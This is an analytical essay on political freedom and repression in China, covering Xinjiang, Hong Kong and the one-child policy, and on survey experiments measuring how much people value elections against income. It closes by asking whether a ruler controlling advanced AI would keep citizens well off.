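Chinese journalists can't openly investigate whether the government undercounted the Covid-19 deaths of early 2023, and Chinese voters can't remove officials over it. Nearly everyone in China lives under these kinds of restrictions, though many people seldom run into them. A much smaller number have lost nearly all their liberty, in prisons, camps or closely policed towns, and national averages barely reflect what has happened to them.

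### Rules for nearly everyone

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* gives China 9 points out of 100. China scores minus 2 out of 40 for political rights. It earned one point for its safeguards against corruption but lost three because the government is deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of minority regions. It scores 11 out of 60 for civil liberties. Six of those 11 points, more than half, come from questions about private life, such as marriage, work, business and moving house, although these questions account for only 16 of the 60 available points.

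*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives China 0.04 out of 1 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which ranks it 171st of 179 countries. Denmark ranks first with 0.88, and North Korea scores 0.01. The specialists behind the two scores for China probably read many of the same reports, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, but the basic facts aren't in dispute.

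Nobody in China votes directly for a national leader. The Communist Party leadership picks the president and premier in advance, and the National People's Congress, a legislature of almost 3,000 members, approves them. In 2023 it gave Xi Jinping a third term as president with no votes against. People vote directly only for village committees and the lowest-level people's congresses. By law, anyone with ten supporters' signatures can stand for a county congress, but officials often keep independents off the ballot through harassment, fraud or detention. The Communist Party allows eight small parties to exist if they accept its leadership. Freedom House reports that nearly everyone who has tried to found an independent party is in prison, under house arrest or abroad.

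Workers may join only the government's own trade union federation, but they still strike. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor recorded nearly 2,500 strikes and other labour protests in 2025, up from about 1,600 the year before, and surely missed some. People also complain loudly online about public affairs, and courts treat ordinary civil disputes more fairly than political cases. The party is much less tolerant of people who organise or who criticise its leaders.

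Censorship extends beyond narrowly political topics. The party sends news outlets daily instructions and blocks thousands of foreign websites. In August 2025, a school bullying case in Sichuan province set off unusually large protests, which police broke up by force. Censors later removed videos of both the bullying and the police response.

### Automated censorship and surveillance

Much of this control now relies on software. Telecommunications companies must scan the faces of new phone and internet customers. Cameras, often with facial recognition, cover many city streets and much public transport. In July 2025, the police ministry launched a pilot of a national digital identity that gives each user a single code to use on every platform that checks identities. The government says it protects against fraud, but rights defenders fear it will let the police track a person across platforms.

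Language models can also read what people write. In March 2025, the news site TechCrunch described a leaked set of some 133,000 examples meant to help a language model find sensitive posts. Besides posts about Taiwan and the army, it included a complaint about police who extorted money from businesses and a post about poor villages where only children and old people remained. Nobody has established who built the system. A model like this could pass complaints on to the government while hiding them from everyone else. The ruler would then lose less information than under older forms of censorship, but citizens still could not find out how many others shared their complaint.

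OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. OpenAI did not establish that anyone had built the system. In February 2026, it reported that another user, whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement, had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against critics abroad. These cases came to light because the users chose an American product. Outsiders can't monitor officials' use of Chinese models in this way, so the known cases are a poor guide to the total.

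### Dissidents, lawyers and Hong Kong

The Committee to Protect Journalists counted at least 50 journalists in Chinese prisons in December 2025. Many more people who are not professional journalists are in prison for sharing news. Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer, served four years for reporting on the start of the pandemic in Wuhan. Police arrested her again within months of her release, and in September 2025 a court sentenced her to four more years for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble".

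No reliable count exists of jailed dissidents and lawyers, partly because courts often try them in secret. In the summer of 2015, police questioned or detained about 300 human rights lawyers and their associates. In 2023, courts sentenced the legal scholar Xu Zhiyong to 14 years and the lawyer Ding Jiaxi to 12, after both had attended a private gathering of activists. Police can hold a suspect in secret for up to six months before any trial, and several people have died in this form of detention. Even a small number of such cases matters, because if every lawyer knows what happened to Ding, most will refuse political cases without the police having to threaten them.

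Hong Kong shows how fast a rich society can lose political freedom. Until 2020 its people could publish and demonstrate fairly freely, and they elected half the legislature directly. After mass protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law with sentences of up to life in prison. Over 600,000 people then voted in an unofficial primary to choose opposition candidates. Police arrested the organisers and candidates, and in 2024 a court sentenced 45 of them to between four and ten years in prison. Beijing also cut the directly elected seats from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and had a committee vet every candidate. Turnout in legislative elections fell from 58 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in 2021.

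Nord and colleagues now put Hong Kong at 0.14 on the liberal democracy index. Its people have kept more legal protection than political power. Hong Kong scores 0.15 for elections and related freedoms, but 0.47 for the rule of law and checks on the government, compared with 0.14 for mainland China. Life expectancy is still about 85, among the highest in the world, so the loss of political freedom hasn't visibly harmed people's health. But more than 150,000 of them have moved to Britain on a visa created for them. If an autocrat controlled the whole world, people who objected this strongly could not escape by moving to another country.

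### Xinjiang and Tibet

The most severe repression in China in recent years has been in Xinjiang, a western region of almost 26 million people, mainly against Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. An assessment by the UN human rights office (OHCHR 2022) drew on Chinese laws and statistics, satellite images, leaked police documents and 40 long interviews, 26 of them with people who had been detained or had worked in detention facilities. About two-thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other abuse, such as beatings with electric batons while strapped to a chair. People who get abroad and agree to talk aren't a random sample, so the share among all detainees could be higher or lower. But their accounts matched one another and the documents.

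China's government called the facilities vocational training centres. None of the people OHCHR interviewed had been free to leave, and most had stayed between two and 18 months without knowing when they would get out. According to a leaked list, officials in one district sent 311 people to the centres for reasons that included wearing a beard or veil, having too many children, and applying for a passport without then leaving the country.

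Nobody outside the government knows how many people it detained. Estimates range from tens of thousands to over a million. OHCHR did not endorse a figure, but it concluded that the centres held "a substantial proportion" of these minorities between 2017 and 2019. One leaked set of police records covers about 286,000 people, almost the entire population of one county, and lists roughly 12 percent of its minority adults as detained in 2018. If the same share of Xinjiang's perhaps ten million minority adults were detained, the total would be about 1.2 million. The county may not have been typical, so this calculation only roughly shows where the higher estimates come from.

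The figures for formal prison sentences are firmer, because they come from Xinjiang's own prosecutors. Courts there gave 8,136 people sentences of five years or more in 2016, and 86,655 in 2017, or about one resident in 300. The statistics don't separate terrorism from other crimes, or Uyghurs from Han Chinese.

The government says it was fighting terrorism, that attendance was voluntary and that all trainees had "graduated" by the end of 2019. *Five key allegations in the UN's Xinjiang report* (2022) recounts that the government dismisses the allegations of mass arbitrary detention as "lies" and says graduates are "earning wages and living a prosperous life". Attackers had killed scores of people in Chinese cities, and the government reports no attack in Xinjiang since 2016. Those attacks might justify a hard campaign against violent groups, but they don't explain locking people up over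 an unused passport. The government could also have helped to settle the facts by answering the detailed request for data that OHCHR sent in March 2021, but it gave no formal response.

OHCHR concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, but did not call them genocide. Later evidence suggests that the repression changed form. The International Trade Union Confederation reported in 2024 that the authorities had moved people from the centres into prison or forced labour. In January 2026, independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council described a "persistent pattern" of alleged forced labour involving minorities in several provinces (*UN experts alarmed by China forced labour allegations*). In August, the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists* (2026) argued that state-imposed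 forced labour had intensified since 2022. The coalition is made up of human rights campaigners, and outsiders still can't investigate freely in Xinjiang, so it is less certain that forced labour has intensified than that it exists.

The state has also tried to change how minorities live. It has made children in Xinjiang and Tibet attend boarding schools that teach only in Mandarin. In December 2017, it sent over a million officials to spend a week in people's homes, mostly in the Xinjiang countryside, and later made the visits regular. One woman whose husband was in a centre told OHCHR that the officials were there even while she did homework with her children, and that the children had to learn that their father had "bad ideas".

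The International Campaign for Tibet (2026), an advocacy group, points out that Freedom House gives Tibet 0 out of 100, below North Korea's 3. Tibet's score shows that Tibetans have almost none of the private freedom that earns China most of its points. The ranking doesn't show that daily life is harsher in Lhasa than in Pyongyang, because it partly reflects the same deduction for ethnic policy that lowers China's score.

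Surveillance methods developed for a minority can spread to the rest of the population. Police in Xinjiang used a computer platform that combined many kinds of data and flagged people for behaviour such as contacting someone abroad. They also used devices that quickly copy a phone's contents. According to Freedom House, police all over China now have such devices.

### The one-child policy

China's leaders have also restricted people's private lives to make them richer. Around 1980, they began to limit most couples to one child, with exceptions for many rural families and minorities, because they feared that population growth would cancel out the gains from economic growth. The limit lasted until the end of 2015. Officials fined parents who broke it, and sometimes dismissed them from their jobs or forced women to have abortions or sterilisations.

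In 1983, the harshest year of the one-child policy, health officials recorded more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions. These statistics don't distinguish voluntary procedures from forced ones, so the evidence of coercion comes mainly from individual cases. In 2012, officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion seven months into pregnancy because her family had not paid a fine. The local government apologised after a photograph spread online. Chinese law already forbade coercion, but in 2014 a UN committee was still "seriously concerned" about reports of forced abortion and sterilisation.

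The government credits its birth limits with preventing 400 million births. The demographers Wang Feng, Yong Cai and Baochang Gu rejected this figure in 2013 because most of the fall in fertility came before the one-child limit. Women had nearly six children on average in 1970 and fewer than three by the end of the decade. Birth rates also fell in countries without such a policy. But the earlier decline in China wasn't entirely voluntary, since the state was already pressing couples to marry late and have fewer children. In 2017 the demographer Daniel Goodkind used the decline in other countries to estimate that state limits since the early 1970s had made China's population 360 to 520 million smaller by 2015. Wang and colleagues disputed this too. The estimate depends heavily on which countries one compares with China.

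Even if the official figure is right, the policy did fairly little for prosperity. China has about 1.4 billion people. If it had 400 million more and they produced nothing, income per head would be 22 percent lower. That is small compared with the more than twentyfold rise in incomes since 1978, and it overstates the effect, because the missing people would have worked. On the total view, the policy may even have been an enormous loss, because several hundred million people who would probably have had decent lives never existed.

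The government now wants more births, and in 2022 it began telling local officials to reduce abortions. Women could not vote against this policy or the earlier limits on births.

Coercive birth control continued longer in Xinjiang. The birth rate there fell from 15.88 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019, and in Hotan, an almost entirely Uyghur prefecture, it fell by 59 percent in two years. In 2018, doctors in Xinjiang carried out 243 sterilisations per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 32 in China as a whole. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) found credible women's accounts of forced abortions and forced insertion of contraceptive devices. The government attributes the fall in births to later marriage and better education, which do lower birth rates but could hardly halve them in two years.

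### What the averages leave out

A prisoner can lose both material welfare and political freedom. Former detainees told OHCHR about constant hunger, severe weight loss and health problems that continued after release. In November 2026, Radio Free Asia reported that a Uyghur woman named Rahile, detained at 14, had died in prison at 23. She was serving a 12-year sentence, according to Human Rights Watch's *Reported Death of Uyghur Woman Detained Since Age 14* (2026).

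A person's living standards can also appear to rise while their freedom shrinks. State media reported that 2.3 million people in Xinjiang left poverty between 2014 and 2018. One official anti-poverty measure there moves "surplus" rural workers into factory jobs, and evidence suggests that officials coerced many of them. A farmer forced to leave home for a guarded factory dormitory may earn more than before. The poverty statistics then improve, although the farmer may be much worse off.

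National averages would miss even a very large harm to a small group. Suppose a million detainees each lose ten years of life. Averaged over everyone in China, the loss is

$$\frac{1 \text{ million}}{1{,}400 \text{ million}} \times 10 \text{ years} \approx 2.6 \text{ days}.$$

China's official life expectancy rose by about three months between 2024 and 2025, so nobody would notice the loss. If all the victims came from the 11.6 million Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the average loss among Uyghurs would be more than ten months. Anyone who judges an autocracy by its living standards therefore needs figures for the groups the government distrusts, and those are the figures it has most reason to withhold.

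### Would persecution matter in a vast future?

Delaney expects today's persecution of minorities to count for very little in a sum over the distant future, because minorities would be an even smaller share of the population by then. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, they are few either because the state has assimilated them by force or because it left them out when it settled space and created digital minds.

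A state could mistreat a minority forever or stop it from having descendants. Suppose the minority stays at one percent of the population. If the mistreatment continues into a future with a trillion people, ten billion of them live badly. If the state instead stops the minority from having descendants, and happier people take their place, only the first few million suffer. Total wellbeing is then higher, so a ruler can raise the total by preventing the births of people he would otherwise persecute.

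A utilitarian can reply that each victim counts as much as anyone else, that it is better if fewer people suffer, and that a future without persecution would be best. This is a fair answer to the charge that utilitarians care less about minorities, but it doesn't address the view that the disappearance of a people is a loss in itself. A person-affecting view doesn't count that loss either, beyond the harm to the people who live through it.

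The argument also creates a problem for anyone who puts living standards first. The same calculation makes the comfort of people now alive nearly negligible, so it would be inconsistent to use that scale to judge the camps but an ordinary one to judge China's escape from poverty.

Delaney's argument is least convincing, even for a utilitarian, where it treats the victims as a few known ethnic groups that will dwindle. Officials in Xinjiang detained people for their beards, passports and birth years. A ruler can invent such categories in any generation, and the next might be a religious sect or a kind of digital mind. A secure ruler might have less reason to do so, but if one percent of a trillion beings always fell into some suspect category, there would still be ten billion victims, even if few were Uyghurs.

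## How much people value freedom against income

Someone who thinks political freedom matters less than living standards has to say how much less. The commenter who valued fair distribution a hundred times more than free speech never explained the number. Social scientists have tried to get better estimates by asking people what they would give up.

The easiest way to measure how much people value freedom against income is to ask which matters more to them. The Asian Barometer, a survey covering much of Asia, asks people to choose between democracy and economic development, and between political freedom and economic equality. Their answers show which they prefer, but not how much of one they would give up for the other. Someone who picks development may want democracy almost as much, or not at all, and she doesn't have to give anything up when she answers.

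### The price of free elections

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) made the trade-off explicit in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*. They recruited about 2,000 people online in each of Brazil, France and the United States in late 2021 and early 2022. Each person saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, picked one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies varied randomly in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, public health insurance, whether effort or connections helped people get ahead, and whether people chose the government in free elections.

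Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a society's rating. The price of free elections is then

$$\frac{\text{points that free elections add}}{\text{points that one extra average income adds}}.$$

If elections add one point and an extra average income adds half a point, elections are worth two average incomes. By this measure, elections were worth 168 percent of average income in Brazil, 219 percent in the United States and 236 percent in France. People on an average income would therefore need roughly three times their income to accept a society without elections. The only other thing respondents valued nearly as highly was public health insurance, and only in France.

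But nobody in the experiment was shown a tripled income. The incomes ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so the figures depend on extending the effect of money in a straight line far beyond that range.

The same researchers ran a larger experiment in eight countries in spring 2025, reported in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adsera, Arenas and Boix, 2026). It offered incomes from about a third of the average to nearly three times the average, and added safety from crime to the list of features. The American price, again based on ratings, fell to about 100 percent of average income. The new safety feature or a real change in opinion may explain some of the fall, but the narrow range of incomes in the earlier experiment probably inflated its figure.

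The new experiment also included about 2,000 people in Chinese cities. Adsera and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate a price for that person. The median price was 27 percent of average income in China (about 1,350 yuan a month), 119 percent in the United States and 170 percent in Argentina. The American figure is rather sensitive to the method, and the paper's summary puts it at twice the average income. The Chinese figure stays near a quarter or a third.

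Taken at face value, 27 percent is about three years of growth at 8 percent a year, the rate China reported for decades. A boom that lasted longer than that would more than make up for having no elections. But this only justifies giving up elections if the boom depends on not having them, and the evidence from countries that change regime gives little reason to think it does.

Chinese respondents valued safety more than elections. In most of the countries, going from often to rarely being afraid to walk alone at night was worth about one average income to people. Adsera and colleagues cite a similar result from a simpler survey, the World Values Survey. When people had to choose between freedom and security, freedom was more popular in only five of over sixty countries. An autocrat could offer people safe streets as well as money. However, the experiment asked about fear of walking at night,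 and somebody who fears the police may be afraid at home.

### Is the low Chinese price an adaptive preference?

People in China may have stopped wanting to vote for a national leader because they have never been able to. This explanation is less convincing given that Indians have voted governments out for decades, yet the median price among urban Indians was only 46 percent of average income. It was 41 percent in Singapore, which is far richer than either country and holds elections that the same party always wins.

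Being poor doesn't explain much either. Differences between countries accounted for more than half of the variation that Adsera and colleagues could explain in how much people valued elections, but under a third of it in how much they valued income or safety. They tried to allow for 41 characteristics of each respondent, including income, education and trust in other people. The remaining differences between countries might come from culture, history or propaganda, and the experiment doesn't show which. Argentines put the highest price on elections, and their country was a brutal dictatorship until 1983. Perhaps people value elections most when they remember losing them, but one country isn't enough evidence to establish this.

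Within countries, people who thought their fellow citizens weren't ready for democracy put less weight on elections. They may want self-government in principle but expect it to go badly. Their belief could be mistaken, and a ruling party has a motive to spread it.

Some of the party's opponents share this doubt. In a survey reported in *Oppose Autocracy without Support for Democracy*, 40 percent of Chinese respondents who said they opposed the regime also resisted adopting democracy. So people who would give up little income for elections don't necessarily like the government they have.

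It also covers only part of political freedom. The descriptions of the imaginary societies said whether they had free elections but didn't mention censorship or secret detention. Someone might give up free elections for 1,350 yuan a month but want far more to accept six months in a cell without a trial. Adserà and colleagues think a broader definition of democracy that included civil rights would probably have raised the price in their first three countries too.

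A desire theorist can use these prices almost directly, since they measure how strongly people want one thing compared with others. On this theory, the same autocracy would do much more harm in Buenos Aires than in Shanghai. A desire theorist who wants to reject that result has to argue that some of the desires are uninformed.

A hedonist would treat these prices only as forecasts of how people would feel, and people forecast their feelings badly. To an objective list theorist, they are at most evidence about which things belong on the list of what is good for people. If autonomy is good for people whether or not they want it, urban Chinese respondents lose as much without it as Argentines do, even though they put a lower price on it.

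### Do people want anything besides happiness?

People might value elections only because they expect to be happier with them. One way to check is the survey in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014), in which about 4,600 Americans chose between pairs of options that gave them more of some aspects of wellbeing and less of others. The aspects included happiness and life satisfaction themselves, as well as health, family, security and political rights.

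Aspects of life other than happiness affected people's choices even when the options specified how happy the person would be, so people did not care only about feeling happy. Benjamin and colleagues found that people placed a high value on family, health, security, moral values and freedom, as well as on happiness and life satisfaction.

This finding is a problem for anyone who says that happiness is all people want. It doesn't refute hedonism, which is a theory about what is good for people and allows that they want some things that don't benefit them. The finding is also weaker evidence about political freedom than about freedom in general, because the freedom people valued included having many options in life, and the engineer who isn't allowed to criticise her government still has most of those.

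### Satisfaction in China

When pollsters ask Chinese people directly about their government, nearly all approve. The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* describes surveys by Harvard's Ash Center of more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. In the last round, 93 percent were satisfied with the national government and 82 percent with their provincial one, according to Hickel's *Support for government in China*. Satisfaction had generally risen over the period.

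Life satisfaction is a separate matter, and surveys of it give conflicting results. A commenter on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* pointed out that China ranks around the middle in the World Happiness Report but came first in the 2023 Ipsos survey.

An online sample like the one Ipsos used can easily inflate the score. If 60 percent of a country's people are urban and educated, like those who join online panels, and rate their lives at 6.5, while the other 40 percent rate theirs at 5, the true average is 5.9. An online poll that reaches only the first group would give 6.5. The questions also differ. Ipsos asks people how happy they are, while the World Happiness Report asks them to place their life on a ladder between the worst and best lives they can imagine. A cheerful farmer who knows how wealthy people in Shanghai live might call himself happy and still choose the middle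 of the ladder.

Hedonists should prefer the Ipsos question, though not its sample, to the ladder, because the ladder measures how people judge their lives rather than how they feel. The ladder fits desire theory better. Neither question measures whether people lack goods they don't miss, so an objective list theorist can accept both results and still think that life in China lacks something important.

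### Counting without telling

People may also lie to pollsters about a government that can punish them. A list experiment can estimate how many do. For *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people in China online in spring 2018. They showed one group a list of four kinds of people: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. A second group saw the same list with "the central government" added. Everyone reported how many items they trusted, but not which ones.

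Say the first group trusts 2.1 items on average and the second trusts 2.8. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so both groups should trust the first four items equally. The extra trust must come from the fifth item:

$$2.8 - 2.1 = 0.7,$$

so about 70 percent trust the central government. A woman who answers "three" has given nothing away, since her three might be her neighbours, her colleagues and the police. The drug users are useful because hardly anyone trusts them. Without them, many people in the second group would trust every item, and anyone who wanted to hide her distrust of the government would stand out by giving a lower number.

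An estimated 76.7 percent of people trusted the central government, compared with 90.4 percent who said they did when Nicholson and Huang asked them directly. The gap was smaller for local government, at 67 percent compared with 72.3 percent. People seem to trust the central government more than local government, but also to be more afraid to say they don't trust it.

Other researchers have found larger gaps. Nicholson and Huang cite a 2019 list experiment by Robinson and Tannenberg, in which the share of people who lacked confidence in the central government was 25 percentage points higher than the share who admitted it when asked directly. About 66 percent had confidence in it. A 2024 study by Carter, Carter and Schick, based on two online surveys from 2020, estimated support for Xi Jinping at 65 to 70 percent, compared with well over 90 percent when people were asked directly. Just over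 half thought China's system of government was best. Nearly 40 percent said they would not join a protest because they feared repression, but when asked directly, only 8 percent of those unwilling to protest gave fear as the reason.

At the other extreme, Wenfang Tang's list experiment of 2012–13 found a gap of only four points. He used face-to-face interviews, which made the sample more representative. But people in such interviews sometimes count the items on their fingers, and the list then does little to hide their answers from the interviewer.

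None of these estimates is precise. If answers typically differ by about one item from person to person and each group has 800 people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. A direct question to all 1,600 people would have a margin of at most two and a half percentage points. Hickel adds that list questions are confusing, and that people's mistakes may distort the results more than lying does.

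Hickel thinks the high support is largely genuine and cites other evidence. In one study, political scientists measured how quickly people linked the government with positive words, and found that this implicit trust was about as high as the trust people stated openly. In another, telling respondents that the Communist Party had sponsored the survey didn't make them express more trust. These results are some evidence of genuine support, but a person who has learned to praise the government may also link it with positive words quickly, and someone who already suspects that the state is listening won't change her answer when told that the Party sponsored the survey.

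Hickel also compares China's list estimates of 62 to 77 percent with trust in government of 33 percent in the United States and 39 percent in Denmark. The comparison is weak because a Dane who distrusts her government may have voted for the opposition, whereas someone in China who distrusts the central government distrusts the only party that can rule.

A majority in China probably supports the government, though a much smaller one than the reported 93 percent. But people who support a government don't necessarily support everything its ruler does. In March 2018 China abolished the term limit on its presidency, which allowed Xi to stay in office indefinitely. When Nicholson and Huang asked people directly about the change, 59.6 percent of those who gave an opinion supported it. In their list experiment, support was 22.6 points lower, at about 37 percent, although the margin of error was wide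 enough to include a majority. People who trust a ruler may still want to be able to replace him, and they might never be able to if an autocrat controlled advanced AI.

### What people want when they know more

Supporters of China's government have mostly read news that it controls. Some versions of desire theory count only informed desires, so applying them requires knowing what these supporters would want if they had also read other sources.

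In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) ran an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of the students 18 months of free access to software that bypassed the state's internet controls. About half of those students never used it, and the rest hardly ever looked at blocked foreign news sites. The students weren't very interested, even though access was free.

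Chen and Yang then encouraged some students to read foreign news, for example with quizzes that paid small rewards for answers they could find on the blocked sites. These students read much more of it and continued after the rewards stopped. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that they became 42.4 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. They were also more pessimistic about China's economy and government, and 64 percent more likely to consider studying abroad.

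If only actual desires count, censorship barely harms a student who has the software on her laptop and never opens it, because she doesn't want what is hidden. It harms her considerably if informed desires count, because a few months of reading would make her want that material. The experiment shows that the two versions of the theory lead to different judgments about real people.

The other theories give different answers about the same student. Most objective-list theories count knowledge as a good, so they imply that reading the news is good for her even if it depresses her. But if the news makes her more worried about her country and brings her no pleasure in return, a hedonist should conclude that she was better off with censorship.

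A defender of the party could object that foreign newspapers only persuaded the students, rather than informing them. Opinions in China move easily. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people short videos about a proposed public security law and then let them send the government their views. About 11 percent of those who saw no video sent criticism. The share was 4.8 percentage points lower among those who saw videos supporting the law, and 6.6 points higher among those who saw critical ones. Both groups had received information but moved in opposite directions, so a new desire isn't better just because it formed after someone learned something.

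But the two experiments aren't quite alike. The students had heard the government's side all their lives, and still could, so the foreign news gave them a second side. They also kept reading it when nobody paid them to, which is hard to explain if they felt tricked. A better reason for caution is that students at Beijing universities are hardly typical of China's 1.4 billion people. Becoming more pessimistic about the government is also a much smaller step than demanding a vote.

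The results suggest that access to information doesn't weaken an autocracy by itself. The students who read foreign news passed on only a little of it to others. Chen and Yang conclude that censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to the open internet. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too." A ruler who can keep citizens uninterested in uncensored news doesn't need to block much of it.

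### Would the price hold if everyone were rich?

Advanced AI might raise incomes far above the levels described in these surveys. In the first experiment by Adserà and colleagues, about three-quarters of people preferred a society with elections to an otherwise equal one without them. The researchers calculated that majorities in Brazil and France would switch to the society without elections if it were about five times as rich, as would a majority in the United States if it were about six times as rich. If AI makes the economy a hundred times larger, an autocrat could apparently offer enough income to persuade a majority anywhere to give up elections.

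The newer experiment suggests that extra income matters less as people get richer, whereas that calculation assumes that the fifth income is worth as much as the second. Raising a respondent's income from half the national average to the full average added half a point to a society's rating, while raising it from 2 to 2.5 times the average added almost nothing. Free elections mattered about as much at high incomes as at low ones, so it took more extra income to make up for losing them at high incomes. Adsera and colleagues found that people considering below-average incomes would mostly give up elections for an extra 20 to 50 percent of the average income, and people considering above-average incomes for 50 to 100 percent.

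People would want more money to give up elections as they got richer, and how much more depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. Suppose someone in a Chinese city earns the average income and would give up elections for 27 percent more. If her wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, she would want 27 percent more at any income. If she earned a hundred times the average, she would want another 27 average incomes, a large sum that the owner of an AI economy could still pay.

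Now let her wellbeing be $-1/Y$, where $Y$ is her income in multiples of today's average. Elections are then worth

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.27} \approx 0.21$$

to her. With a hundred average incomes, even infinite wealth could add only 0.01, so no amount of money would be enough. In fact she could no longer be bought once she had about five average incomes. Rawls's original argument that liberty gains on wealth as people get richer needs something like this second curve, and the flattening in the experiment is some evidence for it.

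This evidence is not very strong, because people may be bad at imagining incomes they have never had. Respondents who were actually richer cared more about extra income than poorer ones did. Adsera and colleagues suggest this may be because people who love money work harder to get it, or because people learn to enjoy money once they have it. If the second explanation is right, citizens of a very rich autocracy might keep wanting more income for a long time.

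Getting richer might not make them want elections much more either. Within a country, people with twice the household income put only about one percentage point more weight on elections. People in rich countries do complain more about government, but that doesn't necessarily mean they want more of a say in it. In a Gallup survey reported in Nile Post's *Governance Paradox*, a median of 14 percent of people in high-income countries named government as their country's biggest problem, compared with 5 percent in low-income countries.

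It might also become harder to find out what people want. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes exaggerated their trust in the government while people with low incomes did not, perhaps because richer people have more to lose. If AI made everyone rich, everyone might have that reason to be careful about what they say, and a survey showing near-total contentment would be even weaker evidence that people are content than it is now.

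An autocrat with advanced AI could also offer things that money can't buy today. The experiments asked about monthly income and assumed constant prices, but the comfortable version of this future includes cures for most diseases and perhaps decades of extra healthy life. An engineer who wouldn't sell her vote for any salary might give it up to save her child. Some of the same economists have begun to ask about trades of this kind. AlphaGalileo's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* describes a survey of 896 Americans that compares goods as different as being able to climb a flight of stairs and living in a country that upholds democratic norms. Being able to climb stairs is still a modest benefit compared with fifty more years of good health.

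## Whether a ruler with advanced AI would keep people well off

Someone who gives up her vote in exchange for a high income and good doctors can't vote the ruler out if he stops paying for them. Whether she keeps them therefore depends on how strong his reasons are to keep paying.

China's leaders had strong reasons to improve living standards in the decades when poverty fell fastest, because they needed people to work in factories, pay taxes and serve in the army. 80,000 Hours argues that governments generally gain from looking after their people, since healthier and happier people do better work, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided nearly all the government's revenue, most of that gain would disappear.

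In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies. They think people influence economies and governments partly by voting and choosing what to buy, but perhaps even more by being needed. For over a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to paying for labour. Workers spend much of that money on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work, the money by default stops flowing to workers, and companies have less reason to make anything for them. This can happen without anyone planning it. In the milder version, people stay well off, perhaps on government payments, but lose their influence. In the worse version, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

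Goldstein and Salib's confidence in liberal institutions may be reasonable for a country like Denmark, but it doesn't help people whose ruler never faces an election. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that all humans, including rulers, would lose control to the AI systems. In the autocrat-controlled future, the ruler keeps control, so people's welfare depends on how he treats those he no longer needs.

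### How many people a ruler has to please

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow gave a more exact account of this dependence in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their selectorate theory assumes that rulers want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a formal part in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. It might be half the voters in a democracy and a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

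The ruler has to give his coalition at least as much as a rival could offer. He can hand out private rewards, such as cash or monopolies, or provide public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everyone. As the coalition grows, each member's share of the private rewards shrinks, but the value of public goods to each member does not.

Suppose a water system costs $100 million and is worth $1,000 to each person who drinks from it. A ruler who depends on 1,000 people could give each of them $100,000 instead, and they would prefer the money. If he depends on a million people, the same sum comes to only $100 each, and they would rather have the water. If $C$ is the cost, $W$ the size of the coalition and $v$ what the water is worth to each member, cash is better for them when

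$$\frac{C}{W} > v,$$

which here means a coalition of fewer than 100,000 people.

Members of a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate also stay loyal for smaller rewards, so the ruler can keep more. A member who helps a rival into power can't count on a place in the new coalition, because the rival has so many other people to choose from.

Each general, police chief or tax official whom AI replaces is one fewer person the ruler has to please. If he needs the support of only the handful of people who control the AI systems, public goods become a very expensive way to buy it. If he needs nobody's support, what happens to everyone else depends on what he wants.

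Abundance slightly complicates the example, which treats every dollar as equally valuable. A supporter who already owns a billion dollars would hardly notice another $100,000 and might prefer the water. Even a tiny inner circle might therefore favour public goods if its members are very rich. But they would favour the goods they use themselves, such as clean air in the capital and a cure for cancer, and might have no interest in a village clinic.

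Bueno de Mesquita illustrates the theory with Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled two countries at once. In Belgium he depended on parliament and a growing number of voters, and during his reign the country gave more people the vote and restricted child labour. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he depended on little more than soldiers and a few officials. His agents took hostages and killed villagers to make people gather rubber, and millions probably died.

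Comparing Belgium with the Congo is an imperfect test of the theory, because parliament passed the Belgian reforms and racism had a lot to do with what happened in the Congo. But the Congo does show a gap in the argument that rulers look after people whose labour they need. Leopold badly needed Congolese workers, and he took their work by force. A ruler's need for workers protects them only if they can refuse, leave or bargain. Automation would therefore remove a motive for forced labour as well as a motive for building clinics.

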